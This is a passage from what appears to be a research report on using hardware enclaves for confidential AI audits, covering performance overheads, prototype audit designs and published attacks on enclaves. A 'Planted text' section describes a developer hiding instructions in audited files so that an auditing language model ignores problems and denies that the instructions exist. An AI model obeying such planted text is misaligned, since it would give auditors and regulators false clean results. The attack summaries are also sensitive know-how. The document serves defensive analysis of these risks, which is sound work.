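The announcement also includes runs that are closer to an audit. The library applied three lie-detection probes to 371 examples, again without confidential mode. This took 5 minutes 43 seconds with GLM-5 on 20 H100s, and 4 minutes 26 seconds with the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2.5 on 16. An overhead of 33.4% would add less than two minutes to the GLM-5 run. But the GPUs were spread over five machines, and confidential mode does not yet work well across machines, so an auditor would need to fit the model onto one larger server, as Pour Demain did.

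Slowdowns matter more to an auditor who has to build new tools for a model than to one who can apply existing tools. *Interpretability infra at frontier scale*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, gives the example of collecting activations for three billion tokens. This would take about a year at 100 tokens per second, so Goodfire needed software that could handle tens of thousands per second. At 30,000 per second, the job takes 28 hours, and even a twofold slowdown would mean another day on a rented cluster.

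Pausing the model for each small copy is a bigger risk to an audit's speed than the volume of data. If the residual stream has 6,000 numbers of two bytes each, one layer produces 12 kilobytes per token, or 120 gigabytes for an audit of ten million tokens. Copying that to the processor would take 11–30 seconds if the speed is about the same as the 4–11 gigabytes per second that Verma and Drean measured in the other direction. Capturing all the layers of an 80-layer model would take 15–40 minutes.

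### Ways to lower the overhead

Most of the loss comes from turning off the recordings for the whole model, even though the auditor may want to read only a few layers. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest turning them off only for the hooked layers, but leave this to future work. SGLang, vLLM's main open-source rival, already has something similar. LMSYS's *Advanced CUDA Graph Techniques in SGLang* (2026) describes "breakable" graphs, which are recordings with gaps where ordinary code can run. Hooks could run in those gaps, but somebody would first have to adapt a tool like vllm-lens to SGLang.

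Turning off recordings for only the layers the auditor reads, rather than for the whole model, could cut a run in confidential mode from 2.17 seconds to roughly 0.58. This estimate assumes that the unnamed model has 80 layers, that the auditor reads four of them, and that the slowdown is spread evenly across the layers. The true figure would be somewhat higher because each gap in the recording splits it and adds commands. Programmers could in principle avoid the gaps by writing the copying as a GPU operation that the recording includes. This suits an auditor who knows in advance which layers to read.

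Some fixes for ordinary queries could also speed up audits that read a model's internals. In Phala's *The Serialized Bridge*, having a separate worker copy the data recovered up to 92% of the lost performance, and the same change might help hooks that send activations to the processor. No one has published timings for these fixes with a tool that reads internals.

### Audits that nobody has timed

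The table covers only part of what Pour Demain's design offers. According to its announcement, vllm-lens works only on the residual stream, so the timings don't cover expert routing or input gradients. Copying the routing data should add little overhead, since the record for each token is just a short list of experts per layer. But the auditor would need hooks in nearly every layer, which would remove most of the speed gained by hooking only a few.

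The time needed to compute gradients is harder to predict. vLLM is built to generate text and does not normally run a backward pass, so the auditor would need different software and more memory for intermediate results. The nearest comparison is training, which also runs the model forward and backward. On eight H200s or B300s, Verma and Drean found that confidential mode reduced throughput by 18–21% when training updated all the weights, adding 22–27% to machine time. When they trained only a LoRA adapter, throughput fell by 30–32%, adding 42–48%. LoRA does less arithmetic per step but needs much of the same coordination, so the delays from confidential mode make up a larger share of each step's time.

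These results also give a first estimate for audits that fine-tune a model, for example to test whether a little training restores an ability the model appeared to lack. They don't include the time for steps specific to an audit, such as checking the auditor's training code or making sure the altered weights stay in the enclave.

Long agent tasks, in which the model takes many steps and uses tools such as a web browser or a command line, have not been timed either. An agent working alone generates one token at a time for a single request, and confidential mode slows a model most under those conditions. The overall slowdown could be smaller because the agent spends part of its time waiting for its tools and the auditor can run many agents at once. Reading activations throughout such a task would also keep the recordings off for hours, unless the auditor captured activations only at selected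 moments.

McCann-Sayles and Verma write that Pour Demain demonstrated its controls on access and exports, but they don't report how long those controls took. An automatic limit on the size of each result might add almost no time. If a person at the developer has to approve every export, the wait could easily be longer than the computation.

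## Prototype audits of datasets, code and documents

An auditor may also want to check what a developer trained on, what its software does, or what its internal records contain. These audits are harder to specify in advance than a benchmark, whose questions are written beforehand. Someone searching a dataset for medical records has to look at part of it and then choose the next query based on what they find, such as an odd column. Attestation suits this work poorly because it covers the software loaded at the start, and the auditor writes each new query later.

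*INTCC* (Bing, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) proposes splitting the enclave in two. An analyst's improvised code runs in one part and receives only references to the data. The data stays in the other part, which runs attested software. Results can leave that part in readable form only after an approved function has, for example, added random noise or masked identifying details. Compared with an undivided enclave, the split added less than 5% to model fine-tuning time and 6–17% to data analysis time. The masking function missed about 4% of the places, times and other details it should have masked.

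Other prototypes give the auditor less freedom, by fixing the script in advance or by limiting the answers.

### Approved scripts and certificates

ManaTEE, an open-source framework that TikTok started in 2024, runs a script that both sides have approved. *ManaTEE* (Sun and Choi) describes a developer testing a language model with a standard benchmark script. As in Attestable Audits, the enclave signs the result along with hashes of the model and the script. An auditor could use the same procedure to count the phone numbers in a dataset. Sun and Choi report no timings, accuracy figures or trial with real secrets. They write that even a malicious script could not extract the model, but that holds only if somebody also checks the script's output.

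MedPerf, MLCommons' platform for benchmarking medical AI, also leaves data with its owner. Hospitals run a model on their own patients' records and send back the scores.

*CACTEE* (Akkus and Rimac, 2026), from Nokia Bell Labs, describes a way to turn a script's result into a certificate that anyone can check after the enclave has shut down. The owner of a dataset, model or program uploads it with a public script that computes some property of it. The enclave runs the script without a network connection and signs hashes of the script, its inputs and its outputs. The certificate also includes estimates of where the computation ran and how much energy it used, details that nobody could reconstruct later. The location estimate relies partly on response times to known servers, which a dishonest cloud company could distort by rerouting traffic.

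Akkus and Rimac issued certificates for six datasets, three models and three pieces of software, all public. The quickest audit took two and a half minutes, and the slowest, which counted licences and comment languages in 6 gigabytes of code, took three hours. They did not time the same scripts outside an enclave, so the enclave's overhead is unknown.

They also give no error rates, although some of the scripts can make mistakes. One script used YOLOv3, an image-recognition model, to count objects in photographs. The certificate proves that YOLOv3 produced the count, but the count could still be wrong. The owner decides which certificates to show, so an auditor would have to choose the script and insist on seeing its result, whatever it was.

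### A language model that reads the secret material

No simple script can tell whether a program does what its documentation describes. Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, therefore puts a language model in the enclave to read the material and answer questions about it. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a training dataset contains identifiable medical records. In Rowstron's design, the audit would go like this:

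1. The developer hashes every file and sends the enclave a signed list of the hashes. It also sets limits, such as 40 questions per session and 50 requests for material per question.
2. The auditor's own language model breaks the question into narrower ones, such as whether any file lists patients' names next to diagnoses.
3. The model in the enclave searches and reads the files through a small interface on the developer's server. The enclave checks each file against the list of hashes and stops the audit if one has changed.
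4. After each request, the enclave and the developer's server update a running hash, $H_i = \mathcal{H}(H_{i-1} \,\|\, q_i \,\|\, a_i)$. Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the hash function, $q_i$ is the request, $a_i$ is the material returned, and $\|$ means joining them together. The starting value $H_0$ depends on the list of file hashes and the session's terms. Altering any step would change every later hash.
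5. The enclave answers "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". A filter blocks anything else.
6. The developer signs the answer together with the latest hash. The enclave adds the question, signs the whole record and gives it to the auditor. At the end of the session, it encrypts a log of the model's reasons so that only the developer can open it.

The model can answer "true" after finding one medical record, but the reliability of "false" depends on how many records it has read. Suppose 50 records in a million are medical. A model that reads 1,000 at random, and recognises every medical record it sees, has a 95% chance of finding none. It would need to read almost 60,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

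A search would be quicker, but the developer's server would run it and could omit results. The enclave would detect an omission only if it later requested a file that the search should have returned. A better approach to this question would be to check every record with an approved script and use the language model on the doubtful ones.

### How often the model misreads

Rowstron tested the system on 21 public code repositories that accompany computer science papers. Each audit consisted of five broad questions and took 20–85 minutes, nearly all spent waiting for the language model. The computer had no suitable enclave hardware, so Rowstron simulated it. The model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, ran on Google's servers and received the code there. The test therefore shows how well a model can answer such questions, but not whether the system keeps code secret.

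Two of the five questions were whether the code implemented the paper and whether it had produced the paper's results. When Rowstron supplied the wrong paper, the system correctly answered no to both questions for all 21 repositories. With the right paper, 37 of the 42 answers were yes. Rowstron inspected the other five answers and thought they were correct. One repository, for instance, seemed to contain only a skeleton of the system in the paper.

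The other three questions were about the code's completeness, quality and cryptography. These have nothing to do with the paper, yet 18 of the 63 answers to them, or 29%, changed when Rowstron swapped the papers. Rowstron reports less than 20%, which is correct only as a share of all 105 answers.

These questions had no answer key, so Rowstron checked the verdicts by giving them and the code to Gemini CLI, a programming tool that used the same model. It disagreed with 11 of the 63 verdicts, although in three of those cases it disagreed only with the reasons. An independent check might have found more errors. In one audit, the system concluded both that the code did not implement the paper and that the code seemed complete and tested.

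Rowstron replies that the answers that changed were borderline and that auditors should read the full verdict instead of the one-word summary. But the auditor's model writes the full verdict from the enclave's short answers, without seeing the code, so it can also be wrong. According to one verdict, a repository had no documentation or list of required software, but Gemini CLI found both.

### Planted text

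A developer could hide an instruction in its files, such as a comment telling the model to ignore any problems. Rowstron accepts that the design cannot prevent this, because the model has to read the files. But the developer would have to plant the instruction before the audit, and the signed record would preserve evidence of it. The auditor could also ask whether the files contain such instructions. Rowstron did not test how often these instructions succeed.

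This might deter a developer that expects the auditor to investigate. But if the planted text works, the auditor gets a clean result and has little reason to demand the encrypted log. The text could also include an instruction to deny that it exists. If the enclave uses an open-weight model, the developer can test the text on its own copy until it works reliably.

### How much the answers reveal

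Each answer is one of four words, so it carries at most two bits of information, and the answers to 40 questions carry at most 80 bits. Seven of the 21 test audits used more than 40 questions, so a strict limit of 40 would have ended them early.

Answers in ordinary sentences are more useful but can reveal much more. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) tested such answers from three open-weight models, with 7–9 billion parameters, running on an H100 in confidential mode. The models answered questions about a private document, found categories shared by several private collections, and answered questions from a private database. They were supposed to keep names, places, dates and contact details secret.

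To protect these details, Duddu and He trained each model to resist leaking them while they disturbed its internal activations to provoke a leak. They also had another model, Qwen3-8B, check every answer and rewrite any that revealed a secret. The table gives the range across the three models and three tasks.

| Type of question | Outputs that leaked a secret, unprotected | Outputs that leaked a secret, protected |
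|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0–21% | 0–4% |
| Designed to force a leak | 49–100% | 0–4% |
| Asking the model to describe or spell out a secret | 15–100% | 1–5% |

The protection had little effect on accuracy for questions about a document. The models scored 0.62–0.80 for word overlap with the correct answer, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.64–0.81 without protection. But one model's score for finding shared categories fell from 0.78 to 0.64. An answer took 2–3 seconds to generate, and the check added 8.6 seconds. Rewriting, when necessary, added another 29.4 seconds.

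Duddu and He describe their leakage rates as lower bounds, because they counted only secrets that an automatic detector, Microsoft's Presidio, had identified. The masking function that Bing and colleagues tested also uses Presidio, so its 4% miss rate gives a rough idea of how many secrets went uncounted. Qwen3-8B also judged whether answers leaked secrets indirectly, so it may have overlooked the same leaks in both roles. All the attacks came from the person asking questions, and none used text planted in the documents. A developer's trade secrets would be harder to detect than names and dates.

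In the database test, the model read every record in a fixed order so that the host could not tell which ones were relevant. At 2–3 seconds per record, reading the 60,000 records in the earlier example would take about 33 to 50 hours, unless the enclave processed several at once. Duddu and He consider reading more than 100,000 records impractical.

### Was the model trained on this dataset?

In all these designs, the developer supplies the material. Attestation can prove that an enclave examined a dataset with a particular hash, but not that the developer trained the model on it. The developer could train on the original dataset and submit a copy without the medical records.

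The best evidence would come from training the model inside an enclave. In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) built a system whose attestations contain hashes of the training data, the settings and the finished model. An auditor could compare the dataset's hash with the one in the audit record, and the model's hash with the one users receive in the scheme by Schnabl and colleagues.

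Large datasets complicate this because they do not fit in the enclave's memory. The training software reads records from disk in random order, and the host could alter one after the enclave has checked it. *PAL\*M* therefore hashes each record $d_i$ together with its position $i$ as the software reads it, and multiplies the results:

$$\mathrm{MSH} = \prod_i h(d_i \,\|\, i)$$

The multiplication is modulo a large prime, which keeps the product a fixed size. The product is the same whatever order the records are read in, but it changes if a record is replaced or moved to another position. An ordinary hash from an earlier audit would not match this product, so the system can also certify that both came from the same data. Developers usually process text before training on it, and that step needs its own attestation.

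Recording the data this way increased the time to train GPT-2 on BookCorpus from 401 to 425 minutes, or 5.9%. For fine-tuning models with 4–8 billion parameters, the increase was about 2% at most. Both increases are relative to training that already ran in an enclave. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave training across several machines to future work, so the method is not ready for frontier models.

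Even a perfect record of one training run does not rule out earlier training on other data. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) suggests testing whether the starting weights are random. If the developer started from an existing model, the auditor would need records of that model's training as well.

For a model trained outside an enclave, the developer can provide copies of the model saved during training and a list of the data used between one copy and the next. A verifier then repeats some of the training steps and compares the results. The list could still be false. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes how to substitute other records while keeping the changes to the model almost identical. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) notes that a model can therefore appear both to have been trained on a record and not to have been.

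*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes checks that make forgery harder. The developer commits in advance to the random numbers that training will use. The verifier also relies on a model's tendency to fit recent training data unusually well for a time, which helps to show whether a record was used. These checks caught every attack then known on the older method. But according to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), the verifier needs to see the data, weights and code. An enclave could in principle run the checks without revealing this material.

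An auditor who can see only a model's outputs can use membership inference, a statistical test of whether a particular record was in the training data. An auditor looking for forbidden data would need to verify that a dataset was not used, which *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* lists as an unsolved problem.

Cryptography could provide the link without an enclave. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which the developer commits to a dataset and a model, proves that training on the dataset produced the model, and later answers questions about both without revealing either. Such proofs are slow. Chantasantitam and colleagues cite about 15 minutes for a single training step of VGG11, an image-recognition model far smaller than today's language models.

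Source code is easier to link to the program in use. A system like CACTEE can compile secret code in an enclave and sign hashes of both the source and the compiled program. The auditor can then compare the program's signed hash with the one in a later attestation report.

Internal documents have no equivalent step. A developer could leave out an incriminating email and hash the rest, and every signature would still be valid. To detect the omission, the auditor would need hashes that the developer handed over when it created the records, or direct access to the systems that store those records.

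## Attack experiments: what leaks from an enclave

Every design and prototype so far assumes that an enclave hides its contents from whoever runs the machine. Researchers have tested that assumption by attacking working enclaves. They have stolen the keys that sign attestation reports, using equipment that costs less than $1,000. In another experiment, they recovered more than half of a set of prompts word for word from an Intel TDX enclave without touching the hardware.

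### How researchers measure a leak

The result of an attack depends on what access the attacker has. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, sorts attackers by privilege into outsiders, compromised co-tenants (other customers on the same machine), malicious operators, and compromised peer agents. For an audit, it helps to separate an operator who controls only the host's software from someone who can also physically open the server. The weakest attacker sees only encrypted traffic on the network.

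In most attack papers, the attacker is a stranger or a rogue cloud company. In an audit, the attacker may be one of the parties, such as the developer, who ran the host in the Gemini pilot. This matters because some attacks work only if the attacker already has the model's weights or vocabulary, which a developer always has.

Researchers also measure success in several ways. The strictest measure is the share of secrets recovered exactly. Similarity scores are more lenient, so a recovered prompt with one wrong word still scores highly. They are the better guide for an auditor worried about contamination, because a slightly garbled question is still useful training data. When an attacker only guesses the topic of a conversation, the usual measures are precision (the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic) and recall (the share of conversations on the topic that are flagged).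 For physical attacks, the price of the equipment matters most, since companies that rely on enclaves have often argued that only a well-funded laboratory could carry out such attacks.

### Three attacks on server memory

Server processors encrypt an enclave's memory in a way that always gives the same result for the same input. If $m$ is a block of data, $a$ its address in memory and $K$ the secret key, the memory module stores

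$$c = E_K(a, m)$$

When an enclave writes the same data to the same address twice, the same ciphertext appears twice. An observer can't decrypt it but can see the repetition. If the data has only a few possible values, the observer can work out which ciphertext stands for which value.

Intel's older SGX design for personal computers avoided this by varying the encryption with every write. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), Intel discontinued that design partly because of its performance. It also protected far too little memory for AI. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) explain that switching to repeatable encryption helped raise the limit from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

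In 2025, two research teams published three attacks that exploit this weakness. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module.

Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built the board used in the Battering RAM attack for less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven. The board interferes with memory addresses so that the attacker can reach protected data. SecurityWeek reported that the researchers could read SGX-protected memory in plain text on Intel servers and broke SEV's attestation on fully patched AMD servers. The board works only with DDR4 memory, but the researchers think a more advanced one might work with its successor, DDR5.

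WireTap, a passive attack by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, also used DDR4. Its equipment came from second-hand electronics and cost less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that the researchers extracted an SGX machine's attestation key within 45 minutes.

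The same group extended the method to DDR5 in TEE.fail, so that it worked on current servers. Their equipment again cost less than $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues took attestation keys from Intel machines that Intel's own system rated as fully up to date. They also extracted signing keys from a program in an AMD SEV-SNP virtual machine. AMD's newest chips have a feature that hides ciphertext from the host's software, but it does not stop someone from reading the ciphertext off the memory's wiring.

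All three attacks require physical access, and in TEE.fail the attackers also controlled the host's operating system. Battering RAM suggests that a short visit to the server would be enough, and lists as possible attackers rogue cloud employees, data centre technicians, law enforcement and anyone who could tamper with memory modules during manufacturing or shipping. A developer that hosts its own audit already has the same access.

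### Why a stolen attestation key is worse than a stolen secret

An attacker who reads one enclave's memory gets whatever that enclave holds, but one who steals its attestation key can fake new enclaves. The attacker can then "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware" while running the code without enclave protection (WireTap researchers, quoted in The Hacker News, 2025).

Chuang and colleagues used a stolen Intel key to sign SGX and TDX reports for unprotected software. They also passed off an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, so AI software seemed to be running on a confidential GPU when it was not. They demonstrated this on applications built with dstack, the platform that Cove's audit software uses.

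An attacker could therefore forge a report with a key stolen from any affected Intel server, without touching the machine the parties meant to use. The report would pass verification as long as Intel has not revoked the key and the verifier does not check which machine the key came from. Whoever offers to supply the enclave could present such a report and receive the auditor's prompts, the developer's weights, or both.

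Forgery also damages the audit's value as proof. In the Attestable Audits protocol, a regulator or customer relies on a signed record that a certain model got a certain score. With a stolen key, a developer could sign a score for a test that never ran. Once the theft was discovered, nobody could be sure which earlier reports signed with that key were real. The dates in a public log would help only if investigators knew when the theft happened.

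Better protection for the attestation key would still leave other keys in an enclave exposed. Chuang and colleagues also took a private key directly from an enclave belonging to Secret, a blockchain system, and used it to obtain the master key for the whole network. An audit enclave holds a similarly valuable key, the short one that decrypts the model's weights. An attacker with that key and a copy of the encrypted file would not need to read hundreds of gigabytes from memory. The researchers did not try this on a model.

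Some attacks can steal keys without physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that extracts the seed used to derive the key that signs attestation reports. Milan is an older generation, but an audit that accepts reports from any genuine AMD chip would also accept reports from Milan chips.

GPUs look safer from interposers because their memory is in the same package as the chip, although the unencrypted links between H100s or H200s remain exposed. Outside scrutiny of GPUs is limited. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reports that only one component of the system, the driver module in the operating system's kernel, was open source, and the paper relies on guesses about how some of the others worked. It still identifies security weaknesses, which the researchers reported to NVIDIA, so a lack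 of published attacks on GPU memory is only mildly reassuring.

### The manufacturers' answer, and what can be done

Intel and AMD both say these attacks are outside what their products defend against. Intel (2025) cites a 2021 paper in which it had already said so, and did not plan to list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It kept this position in its *TEE.fail* (2025) announcement, which covers 4th and 5th generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigation.

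The manufacturers' position is consistent, and customers could have read it before buying. But many people use enclaves because they don't want to trust the operator, and that position in effect requires them to trust the operator with the hardware.

A software update won't repair the encryption. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it cannot change the memory encryption engine on existing chips with software. *TEE Anchor* describes waiting for new hardware as unrealistic, which leaves partial defences.

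Intel says that an optional integrity-checking mode on its 5th generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM, which interfere with memory addresses. It does not present the mode as a defense against attacks that only observe memory traffic.

**Revocation.** The TEE.fail researchers built a bot that issued fake attestations signed with a genuine key. Intel revoked the key in November 2025. Revocation adds almost no work for a verifier, but the verifier has to download the new list. The sample checking tool that came with the bot used an old copy of the list and kept accepting the forgeries. Intel also can't revoke a key unless it knows the key was stolen, and a developer that stole one to cheat on audits would not disclose the theft.

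**Firmware updates** fix mistakes in the manufacturer's code. In a 2025 review, Google found vulnerabilities in the firmware that manages TDX, and Intel fixed them in later versions. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* describes how outsiders can use attestation to check that a machine has the update. The host has to install each update, and the auditor has to reject machines that lack it.

**Proof of location** is the most relevant defence against physical attacks. *Mind the Gap* describes a protocol that combines the chip maker's attestation with one from the data centre's operator, so a key stolen from a server outside the data centre would no longer be enough. Intel has announced a similar endorsement by the machine's owner. Chuang and colleagues suggest a stricter version, in which users accept only specific processors that they know are in secure places.

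Proving a server's location requires trusting another organisation. If the developer owns the data centre, the proof only confirms that the auditor's prompts are in the developer's building. If a neutral company runs the site and controls who can approach the server, the proof protects both sides. The parties would then have to pay for that site, and the developer would have to agree to send its weights there.

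### Recovering prompts from the tokenizer

A malicious host can also attack an enclave with software alone. The host cannot read the enclave's memory, but it manages that memory and shares the processor's caches (small, fast stores of recently used data) with the enclave, so it can learn which parts of memory the enclave is using. If a program looks up different words in different parts of memory, the host can infer the words from the pattern of lookups.

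A tokenizer splits a prompt into tokens and looks each one up in a table to find its number. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues attacked a tokenizer running in a real Intel TDX enclave. They took the role of a host with full control of the hypervisor but no physical access. After about six hours of set-up, they watched the enclave process 500 one-sentence questions, each only once, and used a small language model to clean up what they had recovered.

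They scored each recovered prompt $P'$ against the original $P$ by

$$1 - \frac{d(P, P')}{\max(|P|, |P'|)}$$

where $d$ is the number of single-character changes that turn one text into the other and $|P|$ is the length of $P$. A perfect match scores 100%. The average was 91.5% with Llama 3.2's tokenizer and 94.2% with Gemma 3's. The researchers recovered 287 and 316 of the 500 questions perfectly, and only 26 and 14 scored below 50%. In a second test with invented personal profiles, they recovered complete credit card details from 79.2% of the profiles with Llama and 93.6% with Gemma.

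The models in this test ran on a CPU, but moving them to a GPU would not stop the attack, because the tokenizer normally stays on the CPU. The attacker needs to know the model's vocabulary but not its weights. Hornetz and colleagues point out that a completely private vocabulary would defeat the attack as it stands. It would not protect an auditor from the developer, who wrote the vocabulary.

During the set-up, Hornetz and colleagues sent the model thousands of their own prompts to learn where the enclave kept each token. An audit enclave could make this attack harder than a public service can, by accepting prompts only from the auditor and starting afresh for every test. This is not a dependable defence, however, because in the next attack researchers located data inside a TDX enclave without sending the model anything.

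According to Intel's *TDXRay* (2026), software inside the enclave can prevent this type of attack if programmers follow its guidance on side channels. A tokenizer would have to hide its memory access pattern with oblivious RAM, which makes every lookup appear the same from outside.

Standard versions are slow. In *OTRO*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that even a tuned version made the tokenizer 19.3 times slower and roughly tripled the average wait for the first token of an answer, which they consider impractical for a chat service. An auditor running a batch overnight could probably tolerate the delay, since the tokenizer does only a small part of the work.

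The paper's own design, OTRO, is much faster. It keeps several shuffled copies of the table and prepares new ones while the GPU is busy. On a TDX machine with an H100, it roughly doubled the wait for the first token for prompts of 2,000 words, but that wait was only about a quarter of a second. For prompts of 100,000 words, three of the four models answered slightly sooner than with an unprotected tokenizer, because OTRO also overlaps the tokenizer's work with the GPU's. The fourth, a small Gemma model, was still 1.4–1.9 times slower on long prompts. OTRO needs 1.2–2.4 gigabytes of extra memory, which is very little for an AI server.

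OTRO still reveals the length of each prompt. Lee and colleagues tested how much this matters with 20,000 real chat prompts, assuming that the attacker had the full list and wanted to know which one a user had sent. Length alone narrowed the choice to the equivalent of about 46 prompts. A developer has no such list of an auditor's private prompts, so it would learn little from their lengths. But if it suspected that the auditor was reusing a public benchmark, it could use the lengths to confirm this.

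### When a faster model leaks more

*SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026) exploits a method for speeding up models. For any given token, many of a model's neurons output zero, and some serving programs save time by skipping the weights attached to them. The weights the program reads therefore depend on the text.

Jo and colleagues acted as a malicious host and recovered both prompts and answers from a model in a real TDX enclave. The recovered text scored above 0.95 out of 1 on BLEU, which measures how many short sequences of words match the original. They needed to watch only 100 neurons in the model's first layer, which they located by following the enclave's disk reads and requests for memory, without sending the model any prompts. The attack slowed the model by 3.7–7.2%, which an auditor would be unlikely to notice because the overhead of confidential mode varies so much anyway.

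The attacker must have a copy of the model's weights, which is a serious limitation for most attackers but not for a developer. The attack also worked when the model had a private LoRA adapter that the attacker did not know, although it then needed 400 neurons.

The attack applies only to a narrow type of system. The test ran PowerInfer, a serving program that skips some calculations, on processors without a GPU. An auditor can close this leak by requiring the software to do the full calculation every time. This would give up the savings from skipping, which were 32% of the computation in one model that Jo and colleagues cite, so the loss would be roughly that much.

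Mixture-of-experts models create a similar pattern on a larger scale, because the text determines which experts they use. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier attack, MoEcho, in which researchers inferred facts about a prompt from how busy each expert was and reconstructed answers from the sequence of experts. In Fu and colleagues' own experiment, someone with an ordinary account on a shared A100 GPU could infer another user's age from the power consumption of the whole device, using repeated requests and careful calibration.

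The A100 test did not involve an enclave, and the account of MoEcho does not mention one. Confidential mode also switches off the GPU's performance counters, which removes some of the signals an attacker might use. But large models increasingly use mixture-of-experts designs, so an attack of this kind on a confidential GPU would be more worrying for audits than SparSEEty. After an earlier study of power readings, NVIDIA recommended disabling these readings in confidential computing, though the operator then loses a convenient way to monitor its machines. A developer that hosts the audit could still put a meter on the server's power supply, but nobody has shown that such a crude reading would reveal a prompt.

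Ordinary computers leak through their caches too. *I Know What You Said* (2025) recovered text from models running locally with llama.cpp, the same program that Hornetz and colleagues attacked. The recovered text was 94.8% similar to the original for answers and 82.7% for prompts. The test did not use an enclave, so it shows that the programs leak but not that the attack would work through TDX's extra barriers.

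### What encrypted traffic gives away

Chatbots usually send their answers a few words at a time. Encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of each packet. Anyone on the network path, including an internet provider or whoever runs the data centre's network, can record both.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether this is enough to identify a topic. They sent 28 commercial models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions, and trained classifiers on the encrypted traffic. For 17 of the models, the classifiers scored above 98% on a measure that combines precision and recall. Google's and Amazon's models leaked less, with scores of 82–84% and 71–78%.

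They also estimated what would happen if only about one conversation in 10,000 were on the target topic. For 17 models, the attacker could find 5–20% of the target conversations with no false alarms. That estimate is uncertain because even if none of the 11,716 unrelated questions had set off a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about one in 3,900. At that rate, false alarms would outnumber real finds.

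An attacker watching an audit would have an easier job, because all the traffic comes from the auditor and there are no unrelated conversations to search through. A developer spying on the audit might only want to know whether a given day's prompts are about biology or hacking.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *NETECHO*, tried to recover whole conversations. They used a language model to generate text that fitted the observed traffic, guided by a database of similar conversations collected from the same service. On medical and legal conversations, they recovered about 70% of the information on average. They counted an attempt as successful if the recovered text was at least 50% similar in meaning to the original, so the results are far less exact than those from the tokenizer. The method also depends on collecting similar conversations in advance, which is difficult if the auditor's questions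 are unusual.

Both studies attacked ordinary AI services. An enclave would not help by itself, since the traffic leaves it in encrypted form anyway.

Service providers can pad packets with random data, group several tokens together or insert fake packets. McDonald and Bar Or found that each of these reduces the leak without eliminating it. Zhang and colleagues found a complete defence in only one of the seven types of service they examined, partly because users dislike waiting for text to arrive in large blocks.

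Most audits don't need live answers. The auditor can upload all the prompts in one file, and the enclave can return all the answers in another, padded to a fixed size. This removes the pattern that both attacks rely on, but it uses some extra bandwidth and delays all results until the end. The host could still roughly estimate how much the model wrote from the total running time. Live red-teaming is harder to protect because the tester needs each answer before writing the next prompt. Neither study examined the encrypted traffic between a processor and a GPU, which a host might also be able to time.

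### Who could use these attacks in an audit

| Attack | Tested on a real enclave? | Who could use it in an audit | What it threatens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Yes, Intel SGX and AMD SEV | Anyone who can open the server | Questions, weights and proof |
| WireTap | Yes, Intel SGX | Anyone with physical access to an affected machine | Questions, weights and proof |
| TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues | Yes, Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Anyone with physical access to an affected machine | Questions, weights and proof |
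| TDXRay, Hornetz and colleagues | Yes, Intel TDX | The host | Questions |
| SparSEEty, Jo and colleagues | Yes, Intel TDX without a GPU | A host that has the weights, such as the developer | Questions and answers |
| Expert routing and power, Fu and colleagues | No | The host or a co-tenant | Facts about the questions, possibly answers |
| Whisper Leak and NetEcho | No | Anyone on the network path | Topics, and parts of questions and answers |

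The auditor's questions are more exposed than the developer's weights. Every attack in the table threatens the questions in some way, while only the physical attacks and forged attestations threaten the weights. This partly reflects what researchers chose to study, but questions are also easier to steal because they are short and the software handles them one word at a time.

The risks depend on who hosts the audit. If the developer does, the auditor's questions are exposed to an opponent with every kind of access in the table. If the auditor does, the developer's weights are exposed instead. Even a neutral host would add a risk for the developer, since one bribed technician could be enough to leak the weights.

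### ANSSI's verdict, and enclaves as one layer

ANSSI published its position on confidential computing on 17 October 2025, eleven days before Intel and AMD responded publicly to TEE.fail. The agency concluded that enclaves are too weak to keep data secret and unaltered if a hostile administrator mounts a targeted, active attack. It also noted that the technology lacks security certifications. It found that confidential computing alone does not meet the requirements in section 19.6 of SecNumCloud, the French security standard for cloud services.

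Later experiments support this verdict. TDXRay and SparSEEty are the kind of targeted attack ANSSI had in mind, and both worked against TDX without physical access. An auditor who regards the developer as hostile should not let it host the enclave.

ANSSI still considers enclaves valuable as one of several barriers against an attacker. Forough and colleagues point out that software protections alone cannot replace enclaves, since an operator with enough privileges can bypass them.

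The case for enclaves is strongest in comparison with an ordinary API, where an employee could copy prompts by accident. Someone would have to deliberately modify the hypervisor or install a circuit board to get the same prompts from a well-built enclave. Fear of discovery may not deter an attacker, though, because KU Leuven says that Battering RAM leaves no trace.

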